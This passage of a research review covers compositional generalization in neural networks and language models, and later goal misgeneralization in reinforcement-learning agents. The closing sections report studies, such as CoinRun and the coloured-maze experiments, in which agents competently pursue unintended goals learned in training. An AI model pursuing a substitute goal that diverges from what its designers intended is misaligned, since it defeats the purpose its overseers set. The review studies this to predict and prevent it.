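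| Commands kept for the test | What is new | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | the particular command | 99.8% |
| Those needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | length | 20.8% |
| Those combining "turn left" with other words | combination | 90.3% |
| Those combining "jump" with other words | combination | 1.2% |

On the random test, a network trained on only 4 per cent of the commands got about 93 per cent of the others right. The length test was hard partly because networks stopped too early, but when Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy was still only 60.2 per cent.

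"Turn left" and "jump" each appeared in training only as complete commands, but their results were almost opposite. The action of turning left also appeared in the answers to "walk left", "run left" and many other commands, while the action of jumping appeared only in the answer to "jump". In terms of the coverage grids, "jump" was a separate piece because no training example connected it to "twice" or "left". The network also did not represent "jump" as the same kind of word as "walk", as a person would. Its internal representation of "run" had similarities of 0.73 to "look" and 0.65 to "walk", while no representation had a similarity to "jump" above 0.15.

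Lake and Baroni considered this objection and added combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them, accuracy on the rest was 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it was 88.4 per cent. A learner that had found the rule would have needed only one or two. Redhardt and colleagues later found the same pattern with rare modules.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found a likely cause by searching trained networks for the smallest set of weights that could still do a given part of the task. On SCAN, some weights served only particular combinations of words, even though the same rules governed every combination. Networks also failed to share weights in much simpler tasks. Those that had to compute a + b and c + d learned two separate adders. After the researchers removed all the weights needed for a + b, the networks still got 94 to 100 per cent of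 the c + d sums right, depending on the type of network.

### Sentences and database queries

Two later tests used more natural language. In one, *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Accuracy was 96 to 99 per cent on sentences like those in training but 16 to 35 per cent on new kinds of combinations. The networks were better at putting a familiar word into a familiar sentence structure than at combining familiar structures. An example of the harder task is handling a phrase like "the cake on the plate" as the subject of a verb when training included such phrases only as objects.

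*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced CFQ, a collection of questions about films and people that a network has to turn into database queries. A program generated the questions and recorded every rule it used, so the researchers could choose test questions that used the same components as the training questions, in almost the same proportions, but combined them as differently as possible. Accuracy fell as the combinations differed more. This difference accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11 to 22 per cent.

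These scores measure more than the ability to combine meanings. *ReCOGS* (2023) shows that three incidental details of how COGS writes its formulas strongly affect performance, so a network could interpret a sentence correctly and still lose the point for its notation. But notation is probably not the whole explanation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds that networks of this kind encode sentences compositionally, but suggests that they may do so only for combinations of words and roles they have already seen. A lookup table could behave the same way if it stored a well-organized vector for every familiar pairing and had none to return for a new one.

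### How later models passed these tests

Lake and Baroni proposed in 2017 that a network might discover general rules if it had to learn many small languages with similar rules. They tested this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) by training a transformer on a long series of tiny tasks, each with its own made-up grammar. Words changed meaning between tasks, so the network could not store their meanings in its weights. It had to work them out from a few examples in its input and then apply them to a new combination. The network made few errors on new combinations of words, including SCAN's "jump" commands, and its answers to small puzzles resembled those of human volunteers. But it still failed on SCAN's longer action sequences and COGS's new sentence structures, which required kinds of combination it had not practised in training.

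Large pretrained models can solve SCAN even when the test commands are longer than the training commands. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave a model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones and solve them in turn. It got at least 99 per cent right however the commands were split between training and test sets. This overturned the claim that neural networks cannot do SCAN, but it is weaker evidence about new combinations than the score suggests, because SCAN had been public for years and the model's training data may have included text about it.

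### Long calculations, two-step questions and mixed skills

Once language models could do many tasks without special training, researchers began to test them on problems that take several steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used multiplication, logic puzzles and a standard optimization problem. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59 per cent of the time, and its accuracy fell quickly as the numbers grew. The problems were new mainly in their length and depth. Dziri and colleagues argued that models succeed largely by matching fragments of calculations they have seen, and that errors compound in long calculations.

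In the simplest version of that argument, each step fails independently with probability ε, and any failure ruins the answer. The chance of finishing T steps correctly is then

(1 − ε)^T.

With ε = 0.01, the chance of finishing is 61 per cent for 50 steps, 37 per cent for 100 and under 1 per cent for 500. Both assumptions behind this calculation can fail. A model that notices and repairs a mistake can still reach the right answer, and cutting the error rate to 0.001 raises the chance of finishing 500 steps to 61 per cent. Later models repair more of their mistakes and make fewer of them, so the formula explains why long problems are hard but does not set a limit on their length.

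A model can also fail a two-step question when it knows both facts. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked questions that join two well-known facts in an unusual way. When GPT-3 models could answer both halves, they still missed the full question about 40 per cent of the time, and this rate was no lower for larger models. Having the model write out and answer the intermediate question reduced it. A more recent multilingual test, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), found such failures in up to 18 per cent of cases. The tests differ too much to compare the two figures, but models clearly still fail in this way.

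When a model correctly combines two well-known facts, it may have read the answer in training rather than worked it out. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem in *The Two-Hop Curse* by teaching models invented facts in separate documents. The models often combined two of these facts correctly when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they didn't. A later version of the study found that models could combine an invented fact with one from their original training without writing out their reasoning, so the weakness depends on how the model learned the facts.

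Skill-Mix, by Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), tests whether a model can use several skills at once. The model must write a short text on a given topic that shows skills such as irony, metaphor and a particular fallacy. Only the combination is new. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million groups of five, and each group can be paired with many topics, so most pairings are unlikely to appear in any training text. GPT-4 combined five skills reasonably often, but smaller models of the time did not. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) then trained smaller models on good texts that combined two or three skills. The models improved at combining four and five, so their earlier weakness was partly due to a lack of practice at combining skills.

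### Can reinforcement learning teach composition?

Developers now train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that reach the right answer more likely. In 2025, the main dispute about composition became whether this training teaches new skills or only makes existing ones more reliable.

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 problem generators to test three kinds of generalization in mathematics. The first is applying a known method to a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on an eight-sided one. The second is combining two methods learned separately, such as finding common factors and finding the roots of polynomials. The third is switching from the practised method to a different one. After reinforcement learning on the training problems, Qwen models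 improved notably on harder cases, only a little on combinations, and hardly at all on problems that needed a new approach.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) think that OMEGA's models failed to combine methods because their training didn't reward doing so. They taught Llama 3.1 8B each of 25 functions separately. The functions alter strings of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. For example, removing repeated neighbouring letters with one function and reversing the string with another turns "tiheass" into "saehit". They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on one group of functions and tested it on combinations of the others.

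| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions for two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

The model in the last row had never seen three functions together in training, and had never combined any of the test functions. Before this training, more than half of its failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination, for example by applying just one function. Afterwards it no longer made this error, and most of its remaining mistakes were in carrying out a single function.

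The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown, a game in which a player has to reach a target by combining given numbers with the four arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17 to 35 per cent, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown itself. This training helped only if the model had already learned the basic arithmetic for the game.

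Other groups have also found that training on combined problems helps. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained models on existing mathematics problems merged in pairs, then tested them on problems merged in threes. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 40 per cent after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, accuracy was 78 per cent, compared with 58. *R-Horizon* (2025) found that even the most advanced reasoning models of its time did markedly worse on chains of dependent problems, and that training on such chains also improved results on ordinary problems.

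In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to update data structures, such as lists and search trees, either one operation at a time or through whole sequences. Training on single operations transferred poorly to sequences, while training on sequences usually improved performance on both. The difference was largest for tasks that split into branches and then merge the results, where models with nearly perfect scores on single operations scored almost zero on the larger tasks.

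Their theorem bounds the chance of failure on a task of T steps:

chance of failure ≤ C × (error rate on single steps).

C is the largest ratio of the number of times a kind of situation comes up in the long task to its share of the single-step training data. If long tasks contain the same mix of situations as training, C equals T, the number of steps. A twenty-step task with a 1 per cent error rate on single steps then fails at most 20 per cent of the time.

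Now suppose that switching from insertion to deletion creates an awkward situation that makes up 1 per cent of the single-step data but occurs five times in each long task. C is then 5/0.01 = 500. The bound is useless, and it should be, because a model that always fails in the awkward situation, and nowhere else, has 99 per cent accuracy on single steps but fails every long task. In branching tasks, some situations never occur in single-step training, so even a perfect score on single steps guarantees nothing. Inferring success on single steps from success on sequences is easier. If a model can't recover from a mistake on the first step, then completing a sequence requires getting at least that step right.

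This is the same coverage problem, but with situations inside a task instead of coloured objects. It also limits how much practice on sequences can help. When He and colleagues tested their models on tasks that needed skills absent from training, such as working in several dimensions, performance improved only modestly.

Studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning can create the ability to combine skills. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols replaced the numbers. When the model's initial training included chains of two problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five, but when that training included only separate problems, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement.

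Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the tension with Yuan's results. One possible explanation is that the first rewarded problems differed in difficulty. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes gets right. Yuan's training started with two-function problems, many of which the model could already solve when allowed many attempts. Krishnamurthy's training started with problems of three or more parts, on which a model that had never linked even two might earn almost no reward. The models also differed greatly in size. Running Krishnamurthy's experiment with rewards for two-part chains would help decide between these explanations.

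### Longer problems and new structures

Most of these experiments both lengthen the chain and change the combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated length from combination using Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They reduced each solution to a pattern, so that 9/3 + 1 and 8/2 + 5 both count as A/B + C. Models trained on puzzles with three and four numbers also improved on larger ones. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the smallest model solved 68 per cent of those with five numbers and 41 per cent of those with six.

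Park and colleagues tested new structures at a fixed length by removing from the training data the pattern A/B + C and every larger pattern built from it. The model learned to use these patterns anyway, beginning with the smallest. Before reinforcement learning, it could write such expressions but almost never did so for a puzzle that needed them.

Some structures remained harder than others of the same length. In A/(B − C/D), the model must commit to dividing A by something before it has worked out the rest. The smallest model's four-number solutions were right 61 per cent of the time when they had this shape, with one number divided by an expression of three. They were right 77 per cent of the time when the three-number expression came first, and 88 per cent when each side had two numbers. For a model with 7 billion weights, the figures were 80, 83 and 91 per cent. Planning ahead is therefore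 a difficulty for these models that counting steps doesn't capture, though it shrinks as the models get larger.

### Does written reasoning fail outside the training distribution?

Writing out intermediate steps helps models answer two-step questions, but the steps can be imitations of reasoning. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch to transform strings of letters and write down each stage. When tested on new combinations of transformations or different lengths, the models often wrote fluent reasoning but gave wrong answers.

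The training method seems to matter more than the quality of the written solutions used for training. One study fine-tuned a model on flawless step-by-step solutions that a program had generated from templates. The model did well on problems of the size it had trained on and much worse on larger ones. Performance fell less with reinforcement learning, which gave the model no reasoning to copy.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small transformer on strings of symbols with known rewriting rules, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the correct single symbol. They checked every step the model wrote. The hardest problems needed more steps than the model had room to write, so it could solve them only by merging steps. For example, if one rule turns `ae` into `c` and another turns `bc` into `a`, the model can turn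 `bae` into `a` in one step.

A model trained to imitate its own successful solutions produced many merged moves, but most of them broke the rules. An invalid move can appear in a solution that happens to end correctly, and imitation then copies it. The reinforcement learning method compared successes and failures on the same problem, so a move that was more common in the failures became less likely. Valid merged moves began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about 12,500 rounds they were more common than the original single steps.

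Written reasoning can therefore work on some problems outside the training distribution. In these experiments, it was fragile when models had learned only to reproduce the form of a solution, and more reliable when training also penalized steps that led to wrong answers. Both results come from models far smaller than today's leading models.

### How can anyone tell what is new to a model?

Abdulsalam and colleagues point out three possible explanations when a language model solves a problem that looks new: its earlier training lacked the method altogether, it could already use the method but rarely did, or its training text contained the solution. Researchers cannot tell these apart from scores alone. Contamination, in which test problems or close variants of them appear in the training data, makes a model look better at combining skills than it is. It can also hide real learning. Yuan and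 colleagues suggest that earlier studies saw no new skills emerge from reinforcement learning partly because they used problems the models could already solve.

Testing models on invented content removes much of the uncertainty about whether they saw it in training. Nobody could have written about func_16 before Yuan and colleagues named it, and the arbitrary symbols in Krishnamurthy's arithmetic change from problem to problem. But a pretrained model may still have seen the underlying operations, such as reversing a string, which is a common programming exercise.

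Training a small model from scratch solves this too, since researchers then know every example it has seen. Abdulsalam and colleagues gave their pretrained model 1,024 attempts at each of 80 difficult test problems. It solved 17.5 per cent of them overall and none at the two hardest of five levels. After reinforcement learning, the model solved hard problems reliably within 16 attempts. The training data contained only single steps, so the model could not have copied the merged moves that made this possible. Failure in 1,024 attempts shows that a solution was too rare to be useful, but not that the original model could never have produced one.

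The rewriting game allows this certainty but is less realistic, because it has a few clear rules, while real skills overlap and have vague boundaries. Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a more realistic test by repeating the central result with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model again produced valid merged steps that the starting model rarely found in 1,024 attempts, and it used them with new variables.

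### Solutions nobody had written

Open mathematical problems also avoid contamination, because no training text can contain a solution that nobody has found. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) had language models propose changes to computer programs, tested each program automatically and built on the best ones. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous best method of its kind, from 1969, needed 49. In 2026, AI systems also proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. These discoveries show that language models can combine ideas in new ways, including ways that specialists had missed. OMEGA's finding that models hardly ever adopt a new approach applies to 2025 models after a particular kind of training, and no longer describes what AI can do.

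Such discoveries are much weaker evidence of reliability. An automatic checker lets a system fail many times and keep only the successes. If one attempt in a thousand works, 5,000 independent attempts have a more than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one success. A system that has to act correctly on its first attempt, without a checker, lacks this advantage. The same system can therefore make discoveries and still fail at routine combinations of skills.

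In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) argue that models that solve superhuman tasks are still unreliable at composing familiar ones. They propose changing the *harness*, the software around a model that controls what text it receives and carries out its actions. An ordinary harness feeds the model its whole growing history, so a long task eventually produces an input unlike any in training. In the design that worked best, the long text stays outside the model. The model writes a short program that divides the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model, and combines the answers. Each call to the model then resembles those it was trained on, even if the task as a whole is new.

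Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with a harness on short tasks only, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, the training texts had at most 64,000 tokens and two items to find, while the test texts had up to 4 million tokens and eight items. Performance on the long tasks rose almost in step with performance on the short ones. The same model without a harness often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. The skill also carried over between subjects, for instance from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems.

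The networks of Wiedemer and colleagues benefited similarly when the designer built in the rule for combining sprites. Here ordinary program code does the combining, so the model only has to learn how to divide the work. This succeeds when a task splits into parts that the model can already do. Less capable harnesses struggled when every part needed judgement and a simple program could not do the job. One learned habits, such as writing out long lists by hand, that worked on short texts but failed on longer ones.

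The remaining failures are therefore mostly failures of reliability. Models do worse when they must combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps, when a task produces situations that were rare in training on its parts, and when they must handle everything in one long input. Training on combinations, writing out steps, using outside checks and dividing the work better each reduce these failures. It is unclear how far the leading models of late 2026 still have subtler weaknesses, such as trouble planning ahead, because the experiments that isolate these weaknesses used models with at most a few billion weights.

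All these remedies also require someone who can recognize a right answer. Yuan and colleagues could reward their model for "saehit" because a program had computed the correct string. In the red-cross mazes, though, correct rewards did not determine which goal the agent learned.

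## Do agents' learned goals break down into features?

Researchers find out which goal an agent has learned by training it where several goals earn the same reward, then testing it where those goals require different actions. The first experiments showed that agents can skilfully pursue an unintended goal. Later experiments tested whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue. In simple mazes it largely does, because the value an agent gives a new object is roughly the sum of the values it gives the object's features. However, these features are not always the ones a person would list, and some goals can't be described by adding up feature values.

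### The first demonstrations

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It still avoided the obstacles, so its skills carried over to the new levels but its goal did not.

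During training, the coin and the right-hand end had appeared only together, like red and cross in the mazes of the first section. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and adding more such levels reduced the misses further. Rare modules helped less in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, but each of those modules appeared in only one combination, whereas the randomized levels put the coin in many different places. Regret-based training, a proposed remedy, searches for such levels automatically.

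Agents can also learn to rely on an imperfect clue. In a maze game, an agent trained to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner learned to go to the corner. When the cheese's position varied within a region around the corner during training, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

"Go to the end of the level" is ambiguous, since it could mean reaching the wall at the end or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to see which the agent had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going. The agent also had a *critic*, a second part that estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was there. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for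 the coin.

In another game, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the icons showing the keys it already had.

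To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, the researchers compared two explanations of an agent's path through a small grid. Either the agent was heading for some square, or it was following a policy with no goal. The probability that the path was goal-directed was more than 99.9 per cent for an agent that went to where the reward used to be, and about 7 per cent for one that got lost.

Shah and colleagues added examples in which the right action depends on circumstances. In one game, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Shields are useful only while monsters remain. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them during training. When these agents played games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained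 on games of 100 steps had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on games of 200 steps.

Another agent earned reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learned continuously, without separate training and test periods. Once it chopped well, it cut down nearly everything and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained. In a version where trees could not grow back from zero, the agent cut them all down before it could learn to stop.

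The third example used Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Its prompt contained ten example arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the computer asks the user for both values before answering. Gopher handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it often asked "What's 6?"

Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures require training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a substitute goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. They expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive bias, since both conditions are common. The simplest way to study that bias is to give an agent a choice between two features of its old goal.

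### Colour, shape or a colour channel?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs. The learned goals of agents of this kind therefore seemed to depend more on colour than on shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to find out why. They first noticed that the original comparison was uneven because the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built smaller mazes with pure colours in which both objects were always visible.

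They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

The explanation is how computers store colours. An image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking only at the green channel. To such an agent, a green line looks the same as the yellow one did, and a red line is hard to see or invisible. An agent that uses the red channel instead has trouble seeing green lines, so it may choose a yellow gem over a green line just because the gem is easier to see.

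To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers preferred each line, and many were undecided. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line. The channel explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour. One agent preferred green lines to red lines and red lines to yellow gems, so it may also have learned something about shape.

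The random seed also produced rare behaviour. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Training only ten agents would have given about a 2 per cent chance of producing one like it.

These results make it harder to check coverage in advance. A designer would list "yellow" and "line" as the components of the goal, but training did not require the networks to treat yellow as one component. Two designers who used the same mazes and rewards could also get agents with different goals if their random seeds differed.

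### Preferences after training on coloured shapes

Brown and Young avoided the ambiguity of yellow by using black objects and red, green and blue ones that each appear in a single channel. Their agents trained in 8 × 8 mazes, where they gained 1 point for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The twelve goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

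Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 copies of these agents then trained on a second object. Another 190 agents had a worthless object, called a distractor, in the maze during some of their training. All 298 agents then faced all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs for each pair. The test objects included a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that had never been part of a goal.

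Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between objects. An agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a single score for each agent, such that

chance of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. An agent's choices across all 276 pairs can therefore mostly be predicted from 24 scores, one for each object.

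The researchers measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the balance between shape and colour depended on the particular features. An agent trained on red crosses much preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

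This seems to contradict the first maze experiments, in which agents followed colour rather than shape. The two groups used different networks, different shapes and different ways of drawing them, and the earlier objects included yellow ones. Neither result supports a general rule that agents prefer colour or shape.

An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly valued blue things and diamonds, so training on a second goal did not erase the first. When two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone. Reversing the order of two goals that shared a feature could therefore change what the agent valued most. Order made little difference for goals without a shared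 feature.

### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, one for each colour and shape, and calculates how training would change them.

The first step is to turn the ten numbers, w, into values for objects. A table called the *saliency matrix*, S, converts w into a value for each feature, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The diagonal entries of S determine how strongly each feature responds to training. The other entries let training on one feature change the value of another, an effect Brown and Young call feature confusion.

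The second step turns values into choices. If two objects have values v_A and v_B, the chance of reaching A first is

e^(v_A)/(e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1),

where the 1 stands for running out of time without reaching either.

The third step simulates training by repeatedly adjusting w to make the agent more likely to reach its goal, with a bonus for some randomness in its choices. The bonus keeps the goal's value from growing forever. Growth stops when the value reaches a fixed level V, which is one divided by the bonus's weight.

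When there is no distractor, every adjustment points in the same direction, which depends only on the goal's features and on S. The numbers therefore move in a straight line until the goal's value equals V. Geometrically, this is a projection, because w moves to the nearest point at which the goal has value V, just as a perpendicular is the shortest way from a point to a line. If g marks the goal's features and Sᵀ is S with its rows and columns exchanged, then

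new w = old w + [(V − old value of goal)/|Sᵀg|²]·Sᵀg.

Suppose that shape has saliency 2, colour has saliency 1, there is no feature confusion, and all the values start at zero. Training on a red cross moves the number for cross twice as far as the number for red. Each number counts in proportion to its saliency, so cross gains 2 × 2 = 4 units of value for every 1 × 1 = 1 that red gains. The two must add up to V, so cross is worth 4V/5 and red is worth V/5. A black cross, which the agent has never seen, therefore gets four fifths of the trained value, and a red ring gets one fifth.

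In Brown and Young's fitted model, V is about 1.43, which means an agent has an 81 per cent chance of reaching a single goal object. With this V, an agent choosing between the example's black cross and red ring reaches the cross first 57 per cent of the time, the ring first 24 per cent of the time, and neither in the remaining runs.

The formula also accounts for the effects of a second goal. Suppose the agent in the example then trains on red rings. It already values red at 0.2V, so a red ring has to gain only 0.8V. Red gets a fifth of that gain and ring gets four fifths, which leaves red at 0.36V and ring at 0.64V. The second stage doesn't change the value of crosses.

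| Training goals, in order | Red | Blue | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.20V | 0 | 0.80V | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 0.36V | 0 | 0.80V | 0.64V |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.36V | 0 | 0.64V | 0.80V |
| Red cross, then blue ring | 0.20V | 0.20V | 0.80V | 0.80V |
| Blue ring, then red cross | 0.20V | 0.20V | 0.80V | 0.80V |

The first goal's shape keeps its value in every row. The second goal's shape gets less value when the goals share a colour, so training order matters in that case, but not when they share nothing. In the second row, a red cross is worth 1.16V and a red ring only V, so the agent prefers the cross, its old goal, to the ring, which it trained on most recently.

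Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light, because the food is no longer a surprise. Brown and Young based their method partly on the Rescorla–Wagner model, which describes this kind of learning.

The real saliencies are less tidy than in the example. Multiplying S by its own transpose measures how training on one feature affects another. On that scale, cross scores 8.9, ring and plus 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Cross and ring have a negative effect on each other, so training on crosses makes rings less attractive. With these figures and zero starting values, training on a red cross divides the credit 67 to 33 in favour of cross, while training on a red diamond divides it 56 to 44 in favour of red. The formula therefore reproduces the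 opposite preferences that Brown and Young observed in those two agents.

### How good are the predictions?

Brown and Young compared their model with several alternatives. The loss in the table measures how far the predicted chances of reaching each object, or neither, were from the observed ones. A perfect prediction would score 0. For the last column, they fitted each model only on agents trained on a single goal, then used it to predict the behavior of agents trained on two.

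| Model | Loss, all agents | Loss, two-goal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Adds pairings of features, without feature confusion | 0.161 | 0.201 |
| No feature confusion | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Ignores every goal but the last | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives all outcomes equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full model performed best in every test, including one in which it was fitted only to agents trained without distractors and then tested on agents trained with them. It picked the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear cases, though this figure partly reflects its ability to predict when an agent would reach neither object. For the choice between the two objects alone, it was right in 79 per cent of clear cases.

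Ignoring the order of the goals hardly increased the loss across all agents. Order does matter for goals that share a feature, but it explains only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young also suspect that their model does not fully capture the effects of order.

We can test whether the agents' values are additive by fitting values directly to each agent's choices, rather than predicting them from training. The loss was 0.092 with a separate value for each of the 24 objects and 0.125 with values only for the ten features. Additive values therefore achieve about 88 per cent of the improvement over equal chances that any set of object scores could achieve. The rest may come from particular pairings of colour and shape, though some of the gap could arise because 24 numbers per agent can fit more noise than ten.

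The evidence on pairings is mixed. The model with pairings had a lower loss than the otherwise comparable model without feature confusion, which suggests that pairings matter. But when Brown and Young considered only the choice between the two objects, adding pairings slightly increased the loss, from 0.082 to 0.086, though it raised the share of correct predictions from 75 to 77 per cent. They did not test a model with both pairings and feature confusion.

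The method also needs a lot of information before it can predict anything. Its 57 settings come from trained agents' choices among the same 24 objects it later makes predictions about. It can therefore predict the effect of a new sequence of goals, but it would have no saliency for a colour missing from all the tests.

Brown and Young also list as limits that they used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, which is a significant gap given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results, because a model that predicts the same preferences for every seed cannot predict which agents will be exceptions.

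### Predictable pursuit of the wrong goal

When an agent's goal is additive, someone who knows the saliencies can calculate how the agent will treat a black cross before building a maze that contains one. The predicted behaviour may not be what the designer intended, because the formula doesn't include the designer's intention. In the worked example, the method predicts the same strong attraction to black crosses whether the designer wanted crosses of any colour or only red ones.

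Knowing the saliencies could help designers choose what else to include in training. In the worked example, an agent that trains on red crosses and then on red rings values red at only 0.36V, less than either shape. If the designer adds more red shapes to teach the agent to value red, most of the new credit still goes to each new shape. Including distractors, such as a worthless black cross, would work better, because the agent then improves its chance of success by valuing crosses less relative to red.

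### When the goal is part of the input

In Brown and Young's mazes, the agent learns a fixed goal that is stored in its weights. Other experiments give a network a different goal for each task and test whether it can act on new combinations. Schug and colleagues built a grid world where objects of different colours earn different rewards. The rewards in each task are the sum of up to three of eight *preference modules*, each of which assigns a reward to every colour. The network infers the current preferences from optimal behaviour, then estimates how much reward each action would lead to when the agent and the objects are in new places.

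When modules in this world are combined, their rewards add up, but the best possible total can be less than the sum of the best totals for each module. Suppose one module makes red objects worth 2, another makes blue objects worth 2, and there is time to reach only one object. The best possible total is 2 under each module separately and still 2 when they are combined. A network therefore cannot solve the combined task just by adding its estimates for the separate ones.

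Hypernetworks, which generate the weights of another network, made smaller errors on new combinations of modules than two standard methods for adapting a single network to many tasks. Their errors increased when training left out one of the modules. They also increased when the modules were split into groups that never mixed, even though the number of training combinations was about the same. Training on combinations that include every module and link them together therefore matters for combining rewards, as it does for combining colours and shapes.

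Redhardt and colleagues later showed that ordinary networks can do this too. They used sixteen preference modules, with up to three in each task. On new combinations, their networks chose the right action about 92 per cent of the time when the task description listed the modules or named them in a sentence. Accuracy fell to 82–84 per cent when the description was scrambled. As with the earlier tasks, leaving out a module, separating the modules into groups or using some of them very rarely made the results worse.

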